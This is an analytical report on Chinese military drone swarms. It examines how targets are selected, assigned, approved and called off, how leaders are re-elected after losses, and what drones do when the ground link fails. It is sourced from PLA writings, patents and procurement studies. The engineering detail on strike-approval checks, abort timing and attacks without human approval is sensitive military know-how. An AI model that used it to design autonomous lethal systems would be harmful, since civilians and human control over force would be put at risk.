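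The lock is harmless when the task is delivering medicine. In an attack, it would keep a neighbor's late bid from diverting a drone seconds before impact. The designers would have to make sure it didn't also block an operator's order to call off the strike.

### False data from one member

Under the averaging rule, a drone cannot tell a leader from a captured drone. If an enemy takes over drone 4 and makes it transmit 100 degrees without ever adjusting, the other three will turn to 100. If an officer is also holding drone 1 at 10, drones 2 and 3 settle at 40 and 70, which neither the officer nor the enemy wanted.

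In a common defense, each drone discards the highest and lowest values it receives and averages the rest. This needs a dense network. In the line of four, drones 2 and 3 receive only two values each, so they would discard both. Researchers have also studied subtler attacks. Dong and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on how drones or other sensors can keep a shared estimate reliable under "stealthy attacks".

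Bidding has a similar weakness. A captured drone could outbid the others for every target and then attack none of them. The others could reject any bid that was impossible given the bidder's last known position and speed, but a slightly exaggerated bid would still pass.

False data can also arise without an enemy. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that different types of sensors can produce conflicting data, which makes a swarm less reliable. An infrared camera may detect a truck's warm engine where an ordinary camera shows only a camouflage net. Averaging the two readings gives a middling confidence score, but the drones would do better to work out why the readings differ.

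### Results that are hard to predict

The result of averaging is predictable when the network is known, but in combat the network changes constantly. Twenty drones form 190 pairs, and if each pair may or may not have a working link, there are more than 10^57 possible networks. Although engineers can prove that the headings will converge in all networks that meet certain conditions, they can't test every network to find out which drone will win which target.

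With a central planner, an officer can look at the plan before the station sends it. In a distributed swarm, the complete plan may never exist in one place, and the drones may change their parts of it before a report reaches the ground. Operators can set constraints in advance that limit the possible results, but they may learn which drone is attacking which target only after the drones have assigned the targets among themselves.

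### Emergent coordination

In emergent coordination, the extreme case of distributed control, drones exchange no messages. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a computer graphics researcher, animated flocks of birds with three rules: keep a minimum distance from neighbors, match their direction and stay close to the group. Matching direction is essentially the averaging rule, except that each drone observes its neighbors' directions with cameras instead of receiving them by radio.

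*Research review of UAV swarm mission planning method* (Jia and Wang, 2021) divides swarm planning into top-down methods, which use logic and rules, and bottom-up methods, in which a plan emerges from the behavior of the individual drones. The *Low-altitude Economy* review says that bottom-up methods lack a rigorous mathematical basis and produce results that are too random.

Chinese authors often use "emergence" more broadly than Scharre does. In the article that Liang reported, CETC describes a swarm as "driven by collective emergence" but also lists autonomous networking among its features. Networked drones exchange messages, so the company's phrase doesn't mean its swarms fly by Reynolds's rules.

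A swarm that uses no messages can't request human approval for a target, and its commander has to put all instructions into the rules before takeoff. The commander could still influence the swarm in flight by steering one drone that didn't adjust to its neighbors. The others would turn to match it, much as the drones in the line turned to 10 degrees.

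## Who approves a strike

Drones that have agreed on which of them will attack which target may still need permission to attack. In 2018 the Chinese author Li Jiafu sorted drone operations into categories by how much they depend on people. In the middle category, a kinetic strike (an attack that physically damages its target) requires human intervention. In the most autonomous category, drones act on their own understanding of the commander's intention. These two categories roughly match what Chinese military writers call a human on the loop and a human outside the loop.

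Li's middle category is stricter than some forms of command by intervention. A drone that attacks after 20 seconds unless somebody objects doesn't meet its requirement, because the attack can go ahead without any intervention. But the requirement covers only kinetic strikes, so a drone could presumably jam a radar without approval.

In the highest category, the drones can interpret a commander's order as well as choose from a list of permitted targets. Suppose a commander orders that no radar in the valley be working by noon. A drone finds no radar truck, but finds a generator truck with a cable running under a camouflage net. Permission to attack any radar truck would not cover the generator, yet destroying it might well carry out the commander's intention. The drone's software would have to choose the target and decide that the order allows the attack, and the commander might learn of that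 interpretation only afterward.

Li's categories describe possible arrangements and don't establish which of them any PLA unit uses. They also don't specify who intervenes. It could be an operator, a pilot or a distant headquarters.

A recent article in the PLA's own newspaper is about as general. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) analyzed the article, which PLA Daily published on March 17, 2026, for the US Army War College. According to the PLA Daily article, which is about winning with large numbers of drones, people remain critical for strategic judgment, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments. That description would fit an officer who can call off an attack when a bus stops beside the target, but also a general who never sees the target and only changes the overall plan.

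The paper's case for large numbers of drones rests on Lanchester's square law, which holds that a force's combat power grows with the square of its size, so 200 drones have four times the combat power of 100. But the law assumes that all of them can fight at once. If one officer has to approve each attack and takes 25 seconds to do so, approving attacks by 96 drones takes 40 minutes, while most of them circle. Eight officers could do it in five minutes, or one officer could approve an attack on a whole column of vehicles with a single decision. McCauley notes that other PLA writers also stress the human role, and he thinks this reliance on human control could make autonomous systems less effective.

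The 2023 exercise in which a control tower ordered J-16 fighters to strike is more specific, but it did not involve a swarm.

### How permission could work inside a swarm

In software, strike approval can be a single check between two stages of flight. Suppose a drone is circling a radar truck. Before attacking, it checks for a message containing the truck's coordinates, a code proving that an authorized officer sent the message, and an expiry time. If the message is missing or expired, the drone keeps circling. If an engineer deleted this check, the drone would attack whatever its recognition software identified.

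Distributed assignment makes the wording of an approval important. Suppose the officer approves the attack, but drone 3 crashes and drone 4 wins the next round of bidding. If the approval specifies only the truck, it also covers drone 4. If it specifies drone 3, the officer has to approve the attack again. The officer might want to reconsider, because drone 4 may carry a larger warhead or arrive three minutes later, when people have gathered around the truck.

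An order to call off the attack has to arrive in time. A drone flying at 42 meters per second, or about 150 kilometers per hour, covers its last 500 meters in roughly 12 seconds. Suppose the video reaches the officer one second late, the officer takes five seconds to notice a bus and press the abort key, and the drone needs three seconds to turn away. That leaves three seconds. If the bus appears when the drone is 300 meters away, only seven seconds remain and the order comes too late.

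### Attacks in patents and research papers

Published Chinese work on swarms contains little about attacks and even less about who authorizes them. A 2023 survey of patents found only two offensive inventions among the records linked to defense, and neither came from the PLA. The count depends partly on what applicants say an invention is for. A method for dividing search areas would probably count as reconnaissance or even civilian, although an armed swarm could use it too. The survey also could not have counted secret national defense patents.

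A 2025 study found no Chinese swarm paper that specifically described autonomous kinetic strikes, but noted that such work may be classified. Chinese researchers do publish on coordinated attacks. *Cooperative Formation and Attack Control for Multiple Fixed-Wing UAVs*, from Northwestern Polytechnical University, lists "swarm attacks" among the uses of small fixed-wing drones.

The paper's baseline, proportional navigation, keeps the target in a constant direction from the drone. When a drone flies straight toward the point where it will meet the target, the target stays at the same angle in its camera. If the line from the drone to the target rotates, the drone turns in the same direction, by an amount proportional to how fast the line rotates. This usually gets each drone to the target, but drones that start at different distances arrive at different times.

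To arrive together, the drones need to estimate how long each of them still has to fly. For a stationary target, a common approximation is

t = (R / V)(1 + σ² / 10)

where R is the distance to the target, V is the drone's speed and σ is the angle, in radians, between its heading and the direct line to the target. The figure 10 applies to a common setting of how sharply the drone turns.

Suppose two drones fly straight at a target at 30 meters per second. Drone 1 is 1,440 meters away and would arrive in 48 seconds, while drone 2 is 1,500 meters away and would arrive in 50. They compare estimates, and drone 1 takes a longer path so that the two can arrive together.

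None of this depends on where the drones got the target's coordinates. The Northwestern Polytechnical team's summary of its method mentions neither the source of the target nor a person who authorizes the attack.

Approval would most naturally come when the drones stop flying in formation and start homing in on the target. An officer's command, arrival at a waypoint, or a recognition score above 80 percent could trigger that switch. The simulated flight to the target would look the same in all three cases.

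The work therefore doesn't clearly contradict the 2025 study. The Northwestern Polytechnical simulation comes close to describing an "autonomous kinetic strike" if the term means only that drones carry out an attack without a person steering them. It doesn't show drones deciding whether to attack, which a stricter definition would require.

Simultaneous arrival makes it harder to call off an attack partway through. If three drones are due to hit after 40, 46 and 52 seconds, an officer who sees the first one hit the wrong vehicle still has six seconds to stop the second and 12 to stop the third. If all three arrive at 50 seconds, the officer has no time to stop the other two after seeing the mistake.

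### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement documents are better evidence of what the PLA wants, because the PLA writes them itself. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

In American usage, targeting has six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing the weapon and timing, engaging it, and assessing the damage. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, while a few concerned damage assessment. Strike approval would normally come between tracking and engagement, so most of the requests concern work done before approval.

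The PLA also requested technology more directly involved in an attack, including technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter and lasers on drones that could mark a target for a missile. Both help a weapon hit the right object after somebody has decided to fire it, but neither determines who makes that decision.

In one request particularly relevant to swarms, the PLA wanted a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometers). Probasco and colleagues add that command systems of this sort can coordinate surveillance and missile engagements and pass information quickly from sensors to weapons. They give these functions as general uses of such systems, not as part of the request they describe. A headquarters could use the same system to approve every attack or to send the drones a general order.

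Another request was for software that supports reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and reward, with "online feedback on human or agent scheduling". An agent here is probably a program that makes decisions, so the buyer seems to have wanted to try both human and automatic scheduling, which is closer to assigning tasks than to approving strikes.

The PLA's terminology makes the requests harder to interpret. The Chinese terms *mubiao* ("target") and *mubiao jiance* ("target detection") can refer to things to be attacked or simply to objects in an image. Probasco and colleagues warn that some of the space-related documents may be describing ordinary object detection.

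The selection of documents also limits what can be concluded from the small number of requests about engagement. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents, found no requests for major weapons systems and largely left autonomous vehicles for later research. An armed swarm could fall into any of those categories. Many of the requests were for small sums, and most had short deadlines, often three to six months, which suits experiments better than buying a finished weapon.

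The PLA's requests for decision-support software better indicate where it expects people to remain. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees these systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Senior commanders who distrust their junior officers' judgment could keep approval at headquarters and use the software to get reports faster. They could also let junior officers approve whatever targets the software recommends. A person approves the strike in both cases, but the software may have more influence in the second.

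### Reports of autonomous killing

Press reports often describe Chinese swarms as lethal and autonomous without distinguishing between the two. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* is a short notice about an article in the Asian affairs magazine The Diplomat on PLA-linked research into lethal swarms for urban combat, particularly in a war over Taiwan. According to the notice, the PLA wants to enable "strikes with minimal human oversight" by delegating battlefield decisions to artificial intelligence.

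"Minimal" could mean that an officer approves each strike with one tap or approves an entire mission before takeoff. The phrase is also a summary of a journalist's interpretation of the research, so it can't establish what any of the researchers specified. Plans for urban combat need particular caution because the Government of Canada's *The People's Liberation Army and New Technologies in Urban Warfare* describes a significant gap between what the PLA says it intends to do on the battlefield and what it can do, although the gap is narrowing.

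Coverage of a Reuters investigation in October 2025 blurred the difference between tracking a target and attacking it. Reuters reviewed Chinese papers, patents and procurement records. In the version NDTV published as *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters reported that China was looking at drone swarms that "autonomously track targets". Taiwan News wrote that China was using DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence model, to develop "autonomous weapons", but the projects it described were robot dogs that operate in packs and swarms that track targets.

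Although tracking can be a step toward an attack, the drone doing it may be unarmed. NUDT's three drones, for example, carried no weapons and only circled the target they had found.

The most direct claim about autonomous killing concerns CETC's Atlas system. In *China's Atlas System*, Gramegna (2026) wrote of the March demonstration that "No human picked the target" and that no human guided the munition. The state television script partly supports this. In CCTV's footage, the engineer Zhang Wei reports that the target has been identified and then announces, "we will carry out an autonomous strike".

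Zhang's announcement weakens the inference that nobody approved the strike, because the people running the test evidently knew what the drones had identified and what would happen next. One of them could have approved the attack just before Zhang spoke, or the organizers could have approved it days earlier in the test plan. "Autonomous strike" may mean only that the drone steered itself to the target, which would support Gramegna's second statement better than his first.

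Gramegna also says Atlas lets one person with a tablet launch, coordinate and direct the drones. He acknowledges that the public record comes almost entirely from Chinese state media and that outsiders don't know how the data link works. He suggests that a new Huawei chip could let drones identify targets without a link, but calls its use in Atlas unconfirmed. Even if confirmed, the chip's presence would only help to show where the recognition software runs.

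A demonstration on a test range is weak evidence of how strikes would be approved in wartime. The organizers had placed all three possible targets, and a wrong choice would have destroyed only a dummy, so they could safely leave out a check that a commander would insist on in a town.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute was more cautious about CETC's claims. It included a quotation about operating "without human controls" and argued that claims from China's civilian sector about autonomous control and swarm intelligence add "some credibility" to the company's. Those claims make it more plausible that CETC's drones can coordinate by themselves. But a civilian company has no reason to develop a procedure for authorizing strikes, so its progress provides almost no evidence about who approves a strike.

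### Why the silence supports neither reading

When a paper describes an attack without mentioning an officer's approval, the omission is weak evidence about whether a person would control the strike. Researchers have little reason to mention approval in either case. A paper on missile guidance, for example, doesn't normally cover the launch order, and its readers don't conclude that the missile launches itself.

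Suppose, with invented numbers, that human approval goes unmentioned in 95 percent of papers on swarms that require it and 97 percent of papers on swarms that don't. A reader who initially thought the two kinds of swarm equally likely, then read a paper that didn't mention approval, should raise the probability that its swarm doesn't require approval only from 50 percent to 50.5 percent.

Secrecy is another explanation for the lack of papers on fully autonomous strikes. In 2024, Chen Huijie and colleagues from the PLA's Unit 92116 published a simulation of drones blockading an area. According to the South China Morning Post, they wrote that few results from simulations tying a swarm to an actual combat mission had been disclosed before because of military sensitivity. If the PLA rarely releases simulations of a blockade, it would be even less likely to release a design for attacks without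 human approval. Outsiders would then find few such papers whether or not the research existed.

CNA reports that the PLA has used reconnaissance swarms in amphibious landing exercises and tested drone formations for "island-blocking scenarios", but writes that the degree of autonomy its swarms have achieved "is not clear".

A test of whether the drones attack without permission would provide much better evidence. The operator could refuse to approve a target the drones had found, and observers could check whether the drones held back. Testers could also put an unexpected vehicle on the range and see whether the swarm attacked it without a command. But the result would apply only to the settings used in that test, and a commander could change them before a real mission.

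### Which node holds which power

The table shows which node holds each power over a target in Chinese examples of each architecture, and in a general case for emergent coordination. A node is "documented" if a paper or a report of a test or exercise identifies it, and "inferred" if it follows from the design or the order of events. Several of the examples had no weapons, so they involved no strike approval.

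| Architecture and example | Selecting | Assigning | Approving | Calling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground station: CETC's test in 2020 | Operator with a tablet (documented) | Unknown | Operator, by tapping the target (inferred) | Unknown |
| Ground station: Atlas in 2026 | Recognition software, perhaps with the operator (inferred) | Command vehicle (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Leader-follower: NUDT's 21 unarmed drones and Northwestern Polytechnical's simulated attack | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
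| Mothership: the unarmed mother drone and its small trackers | Unknown | Mother drone (documented) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Crewed aircraft with a drone: the 2023 exercise, which had no swarm | Control tower (inferred) | Control tower (documented) | Control tower (documented) | Control tower or fighter crews (inferred) |
| Consensus: NUDT's unarmed five-layer system | Recognition software, within an area that operators set (documented) | The drones, by negotiation (documented as a design) | Unknown | Pilots with remote-control links (inferred) |
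| Emergent: a swarm without messages | The drones, by rules set before takeoff (inferred) | The drones, by reacting to one another (inferred) | Whoever orders the launch (inferred) | Unknown |

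## What happens when the leader is lost

If an enemy shoots down a swarm's leader, the other drones have to detect the loss, choose a successor or continue without one, and rearrange their formation and tasks. The successor doesn't automatically get everything the old leader had. It may have the route but not the target list, or the target list but not permission to attack.

### Missed messages

A leader usually shows that it is still working by sending a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. In *Voting-Based Scheme for Leader Election in Lead-Follow UAV Swarm with Constrained Communication* (2022), researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science give every follower a countdown clock that restarts with each heartbeat. If the clock runs out, the follower treats the leader as lost.

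Designers have to choose how long the followers wait before they treat the leader as lost. Suppose the leader sends two heartbeat signals a second to six followers, and each follower misses a random 10 percent of them. If three misses in a row count as a loss, the swarm will have about 39 false alarms an hour. If it takes six misses, there will be about one false alarm every 26 hours, but the followers will notice a real loss 1.5 seconds later. A drone flying at 18 meters per second covers 27 meters in that time. This calculation doesn't hold under jamming, which can block dozens of heartbeats in a row while the leader is unharmed.

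A leader can also fail while its radio still works. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MAGICDRAW-based unmanned plane bee colony dynamic role allocation control method and system*, therefore give each drone a health score that combines its battery level, signal strength and workload. A drone counts as failed if its heartbeat signals stop or its score stays below a threshold. Their patent application belongs to Feihong, the maker of the FH-97A. In Peking University's *Unmanned aerial vehicle remote sensing networking redundancy fault-tolerant control method* (2021), a patent application for civilian mapping drones, the ground station instead compares the drones' positions and treats any drone that has strayed too far from its neighbors as faulty.

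### Successors chosen in advance or from above

The simplest remedy is a fixed order of succession, in which drone 2 takes over from drone 1 and drone 3 from drone 2. A civilian patent, *Aircraft cluster control method, device, equipment and storage medium*, uses a version of this. It ranks the aircraft by importance and gives each important one at least one standby on an accompanying track.

A fixed order is fast because the drones don't have to vote. But the academy's researchers object that planners can't foresee which drone will be best placed to lead. It might be the one already in the task area, the one with full information about the targets, or one close enough to the ground station to relay instructions. A fixed order can also produce two leaders. If drone 2 flies behind a hill and misses drone 1's heartbeats, it may start to lead while drone 1 is still leading.

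A higher node can also appoint the successor. In Peking University's design, the ground station brings in a spare drone to replace the failed one. In Hebei University of Science and Technology's *Flight control method and system for unmanned aerial vehicle cluster* (2021), the ground station instead keeps the faulty drone in service by opening a remote desktop connection to it and sending it flight commands. This might work if the leader's planning software has crashed, but not if a missile has hit the drone.

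Appointing a new leader from the ground makes rival leaders unlikely because one node decides, and it lets an officer reconsider the mission before giving it to another drone. But it works only while the ground link does. *A review on fission-fusion behavior in unmanned aerial vehicle swarm systems* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists designation and simple election as the ways to produce a leader, and describes leader-based methods as suitable for small swarms with an advanced control center.

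Zhao and colleagues at Feihong use a formula to choose the successor. For each candidate, it gives

takeover cost = C / H + D

where C is the difficulty of changing from the candidate's present role to the failed drone's, H is the candidate's health score and D is a penalty for the distance it has to fly. The drone with the lowest cost takes over, and all the others receive the new structure of the swarm. With C = 2 for both candidates, a healthy drone with H = 0.8 and D = 1 has a cost of 3.5. A closer drone with a weak battery, H = 0.5 and D = 0.2, has a cost of 4.2, so the healthier one wins.

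Drones that all have the same data can each calculate the same new leader without a vote, but if a battery report reaches only half of them, the two halves may calculate different leaders.

### Election and the Raft algorithm

The 2023 survey that found only two offensive inventions also found a scheme in Chinese patents in which every drone is a leader, a follower or a candidate. These are the three states in Raft, an algorithm that *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced for computers that have to keep identical records. In computer science, "consensus" means agreement on a record or a decision, and Raft reaches it by voting rather than averaging.

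A follower whose clock runs out becomes a candidate, votes for itself and asks the others for votes. If it gets a majority, it becomes the leader and starts sending heartbeats. Each follower waits a random time, so two candidates rarely start at once. Raft also divides time into numbered terms, as Rutgers University's *Raft distributed consensus* explains. Each computer has one vote per term, so two candidates can't both win a majority in the same term. If an old leader reappears, the others are already in a higher term, so it becomes a follower.

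Harbin Institute of Technology's *A Distributed Center Selection and Communication Method for UAV Swarm* (2022) names the same three states as Raft, although the patent's abstract doesn't mention Raft. The inventors very likely drew on Raft, but they may not have kept its majority rule. They tested six simulated drones by shutting down the central one at random, first in an intact network and then in one that had split into two groups of three. Under Raft, a candidate in a swarm of six needs four votes, so neither group could elect a leader. But the invention is meant to produce a new leader whenever a network lacks one, and if each group gets its own, the method isn't strictly Raft.

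The academy's researchers say Raft's election stage inspired their scheme, but they made two changes. The scheme has no terms, and a drone can change its vote during an election if a better candidate appears. The researchers simulated swarms of 30 to 100 followers and disabled the leader at step 50 of each run. The followers waited 10 steps for it to return, then had 50 more to elect a successor.

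About 70 percent of the academy's simulated elections produced a leader when a candidate needed more than half the votes and the drones had a radio range of 400 units, compared with fewer than 10 percent under the version closer to Raft. The academy's scheme needed about 25 percent less radio range to reach the same completion rate. The simulation left out message delays and bandwidth limits, which could make elections slower in real flight.

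Electing a new leader also requires links between the followers. In Hefei University of Technology's *Unmanned aerial vehicle queuing management method and control system* (2016), the wingmen exchange data only with the lead aircraft, which makes the formation's decisions. A wingman that took over would first have to open links to the others to tell them it was leading.

### Votes among seven drones

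In a swarm of seven drones led by drone 1, a candidate needs four votes under the majority rule. If drone 1 crashes, the other six can elect a successor. They could lose two more drones and still hold an election.

If all seven drones are intact but a ridge divides them into groups of four and three, only the group of four can elect a leader. If drone 1 is in the smaller group, it may keep sending heartbeats to the other two drones there after the larger group has elected drone 4, leaving the swarm with two leaders. Designers can prevent this by making a leader step down when it is in contact with fewer than three other drones.

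If the swarm of seven drones splits into groups of three, two and two, no group has the four votes needed to lead. No drone can lead until at least two groups reconnect, even though all seven are still flying.

Heavy losses have the same effect. If a missile salvo destroys four of the seven drones, the three survivors are one vote short of electing a leader, even if they can all communicate with one another. If each drone has a 50% chance of surviving an attack, there is also a 50% chance that too few will survive to elect one.

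The survivors could elect a leader with two votes if the membership list contained only the three of them. An early draft of Ongaro and Ousterhout's paper included a way to change the list using overlapping majorities, which requires majorities of both the old and new lists to agree. If the drones fail one at a time, the leader can shorten the list after each loss, so a majority is always available. But if four fail at once, the remaining three have too few votes to change the list.

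An officer on the ground could override the rule and send the three drones a new list, but would have to be sure that the other four were destroyed. The three drones have no way to distinguish the loss of the other four from a case where those four are behind a ridge, electing their own leader.

Dropping the majority rule would give the three survivors a leader at once, but it would also let the group on each side of the ridge elect its own. If both leaders had the same order to attack a bridge with two drones, four would fly to the bridge. When the groups reconnected, the followers would receive positions from two leaders and need another rule to choose between them.

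The academy's simulations included a rule that a candidate needed more than 15 votes to win. In a swarm of 100 followers, six isolated groups of 16 could each elect a leader under that rule. Letting drones change their votes creates a smaller risk of electing two leaders, even with a majority threshold. After drone 1 crashes, drone 2 might collect votes from drones 2, 3, 4 and 5. If drones 4 and 5 then change their votes, drone 6 could also reach four votes. A candidate gives up when it receives another's claim of victory, so both would become leaders only if their claims crossed or failed to arrive.

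Several leaders can be acceptable when they only relay data. In *A Distributed Cluster Head Election Method Based on Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, each drone chooses as its leader the drone with the most neighbors among those whose signals it can receive, which can easily produce several local leaders. Unnecessary relays waste some radio capacity. The problem is more serious in a strike, where an unnecessary leader could send a second warhead after the same target.

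### Managing without a leader

The fourth remedy is to stop following a leader and switch to consensus control, so that the surviving drones steer by one another. CETC Information Science Research Institute's *A Distributed Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cluster Autonomous Management System and Control Method* (2020) describes a swarm that has no leader from the start. Its drones have equal status and exchange data to make decisions. According to the patent, damage to a master drone stops the whole swarm from working normally, and the other drones, which fly by remote control, can't search an area or track a target themselves.

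The institute's drones can do both after an operator has loaded the task, and can also make a "rapid dive approach". Each drone has the task before the leader is lost, so a new leader doesn't have to be given it.

A formation that switches to consensus in midair may not have this advantage. If the followers have only their offsets from the leader, they can agree on a heading and keep together, but they won't have a path to follow. To use this remedy, a designer has to give them at least that path before the leader is lost.

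Northwestern Polytechnical University's *A fast coordination approach for large scale drone swarm* shows in simulation that drones can agree quickly even when some are lost and communications are poor. The method also lets swarms from different launch sites merge, which would help groups that temporarily lose contact with each other.

### Rearranging the formation

The followers need new offsets when the leader changes. Suppose drone 3 was flying 30 meters behind the old leader and 30 meters to its right, while drone 4 was 30 meters behind and 30 meters to the left. When drone 3 takes over, drone 4's offset becomes 60 meters to the left and 0 meters behind. The software can calculate the new offsets by subtracting the new leader's old offset from each of the others, so none of the surviving drones has to move when the leader changes. They can then close the gap at the front.

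In *Hierarchical distributed fixed wing close formation management* (2025), researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology present a method that keeps the aircraft close together after a failure, in whatever shape results, without trying to preserve the original one. In *Autonomous Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarms* (2025), Jiang, Ma and Xue reassign the lost drone's tasks to the healthy drones while limiting changes to the original plan. They tested their method in simulation.

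Real flights provide much less evidence. Wang and colleagues' 2019 paper lists robustness and the ability to handle redundancy among the advantages of cooperating drones, but the flights with 21 aircraft did not include the loss of a leader. The later tests of succession by the academy and Harbin were simulations, and no Chinese team appears to have published a flight test in which it disabled the leader and another drone took over. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, since the team would only have to switch off the leader's transmitter and let a safety pilot land the drone.

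### Regrouping without a command structure

*Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments*, a Chinese study from 2025, deals with a larger failure, in which the enemy has disrupted the command structure and the surviving units have to form new groups and divide up the work. It simulates 12 combat units, not necessarily drones, and 20 tasks.

The algorithm first chooses how many groups to form. It tries several numbers, each time grouping the units by location and adding up the squared distances between the units and the centers of their groups. More groups make the total smaller, so the algorithm picks the number after which the improvement slows most sharply. If the total is 100 for one group, 45 for two, 15 for three and 12 for four, it picks three. In the study's example, it formed groups of three, five and four units.

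The groups then bid for tasks through a contract net, in which one node announces a task and awards it to the best bidder. The bids reflect a task's value and attack and defense strength. Units inside each winning group then bid again, with a correction that discourages any one unit from taking too much. Finally, the algorithm offers unassigned tasks again and exchanges those that take more resources than they are worth.

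In the example, the units took on all 20 tasks. Eleven of the 12 units received tasks, although two of them had only one each, at a small net loss. Over six runs, the method scored an average of 2,183 points, compared with 1,695 for a contract net with one round of bidding and 67 for random assignment. Its lead over the single-round contract net ranged from 4 to 47 percent. In a second set of six runs, its average was 78 percent higher than the single-round contract net's, but random assignment beat that contract net in one run, which suggests that it was not always a strong baseline.

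The surviving drones take over assigning tasks but don't select them, since each task already has a location, a value and a priority when the algorithm starts. None of the steps from grouping to the final exchange includes human approval. The study's abstract lists a shorter "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, among the method's benefits. A designer could require approval after the exchange, but that would lengthen the chain.

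### What the successor inherits

The four remedies either determine which drone leads or do away with the leader. A successor may also need the old leader's path, mission plan, target list and permission to strike. The published designs are much more specific about the path and mission plan than about the target list and permission to strike.

| Item | Designs that specify it |
|---|---|
| Path or position | The academy's old leader passes on the formation's center point. Peking University's spare takes the failed drone's place. The civilian patent gives each standby a track. |
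| Mission plan or task | Feihong's successor takes over the failed drone's role. The CETC institute's drones all have the task already. |
| Target list | The 2025 regrouping study gives the survivors a list of tasks, but has no step in which a lost leader passes it on. |
| Permission to strike | None of the patent abstracts, nor the academy's paper, specifies it. |

Whether losing the leader affects an approved attack depends on where the swarm stored the approval. If every armed drone has its own copy of the approval to attack a particular truck, losing the leader doesn't affect that attack, but if only the leader had it, its successor has to request approval again.

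A lost cancellation is more dangerous. Suppose an officer approves an attack at 10:05, and the leader forwards the approval to the whole swarm. At 10:12 the officer calls off the attack, but a missile destroys the leader before it can forward the cancellation. The leader's successor still has the approval, which looks valid.

The original version of Raft addresses this by having each computer refuse to vote for a candidate whose log, an ordered list of commands, is less up to date than its own. If the leader treats a cancellation as final only after four of seven drones have stored it, any four drones that elect a successor must include at least one that has it, because four plus four is more than seven. That drone won't vote for a candidate without the cancellation. The officer would also know that a cancellation without four confirmations might still be lost.

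The academy's researchers kept Raft's method of choosing a leader but replaced its log test, which protects what the previous leader knew, with a measure of how suitable each drone is to lead. In their simulation the measure was closeness to the center of the swarm, so a drone that had missed the latest order could be elected. They encourage readers to adapt the measure to the mission, and a military designer could put the log test back.

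A newly elected leader does not gain the old leader's equipment. If the old leader had the swarm's only infrared camera, its successor may receive a complete target list but be unable to add to it. The academy avoids this problem by assuming that any drone can switch to a leader's settings, including long-range communication.

### Losing a crewed command aircraft

Losing a crewed command aircraft differs from losing a leader drone, because no drone can replace the crew's judgment. If the drones at the river crossing were at level 3 or above on Zhang and colleagues' scale, they could replan their tasks and continue searching the east bank without the crew.

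They could also continue to obey the ban on attacks within 300 meters of the hospital, since software can store a distance. But suppose the crew sees ambulances taking patients to a school farther away and decides to hold off attacking a launcher next to it. If a missile hits the aircraft before the crew sends the order, the drones have no data about the patients, the launcher is still on their target list, and the school is outside the protected area.

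A second crewed aircraft or the headquarters could take over. The new controllers would need the codes to command the drones, an up-to-date picture of the area and a clear transfer of authority from whoever authorized the first crew. They might still not know why the first crew had waited.

Designers could limit the danger by giving the drones a permission to attack that expires unless the crew renews it every minute. If the crew died, the drones would stop attacking new targets within a minute, though they could still search or return. An enemy could achieve the same result by jamming the renewals instead of hitting the aircraft. A ten-minute permission would be harder to disrupt by jamming, but it could leave the drones free to attack for almost ten minutes after the crew's death.

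## What happens when the ground link is lost

A swarm can lose its ground link while all its drones, including the leader, are still flying. An enemy may jam the radio or destroy the ground station, or the swarm may fly behind a mountain. In each case, the drones detect only that heartbeat messages from the ground have stopped arriving, so they can't determine whether their commander is dead or trying to call them back.

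What they do next depends on a rule that somebody loaded before takeoff. There are four basic possibilities.

### Four rules for a swarm without contact

The most cautious rule is to abandon the mission. The drones fly home or land, and all permission to strike lapses, including any approval the officer gave just before the link was lost.

Under the second rule too, the drones lose permission to strike, at least until contact returns, but they keep flying and observing. They can still divide the search among themselves and store their pictures for the officer.

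The third rule lets the drones attack only targets that an officer approved before the link failed. Approval given before launch is pre-delegated. Approval given in flight works the same way once the link has failed, and nobody on the ground can then call off the attack. The drones may take over assignment, because drone 4 may have to replace drone 3.

The fourth rule lets the drones select new targets. Their instructions determine whether they can also approve attacks. If an officer has allowed attacks on any radar truck in the valley until noon, the officer has approved a class of targets in advance, and the software decides which vehicles belong to it. If the drones have only the commander's intention, as in Li Jiafu's most autonomous category, they also decide whether an attack is permissible.

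Chinese military writers have mostly discussed disconnection as a weakness of centralized control. In PLA Daily in September 2021, Zhang Yan and Wang Le wrote that a centralized swarm can no longer fight when an enemy cuts its link to the command center. Their example was a 2018 attack by 13 drones on a Russian air base in Syria. Russian forces used electronic warfare and gunfire to capture six of the drones and shoot down the other seven. But drones with preloaded paths can still hit a stationary target, so even a centralized swarm can follow the third rule.

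CETC used the fourth rule in an autonomous swarm contest it announced in 2018. Ma Jun reported in *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行* that the company banned human intervention from takeoff to landing. In one event, the drones had to find and hit a real target in an area that also contained fake ones, and they lost points for hitting a fake. The software therefore had to select the target, but the organizers had already approved an attack on any real target in the area.

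### One mission, three moments of failure

The rules lead to different results depending on when the link fails. Suppose drone 1 finds a radar truck in the valley at 10:00, and an officer approves an attack at 10:03. Drone 3 needs four minutes to reach the truck, so it should hit at 10:07. This time no crewed aircraft is nearby to intervene.

| Rule | Link fails at 10:01, before approval | Link fails at 10:03, during approval | Link fails at 10:05, after approval |
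|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the mission | All drones go home | All drones go home, even if the approval arrived | Drone 3 turns back halfway |
| Observe only | The drones watch the truck | The drones watch the truck, even if the approval arrived | Drone 3 breaks off and circles |
| Attack approved targets | No attack | Drone 3 attacks only if the approval arrived | Drone 3 attacks |
| Select new targets | The drones may attack the truck | The drones may attack the truck either way | Drone 3 attacks, and the others may look for more targets |

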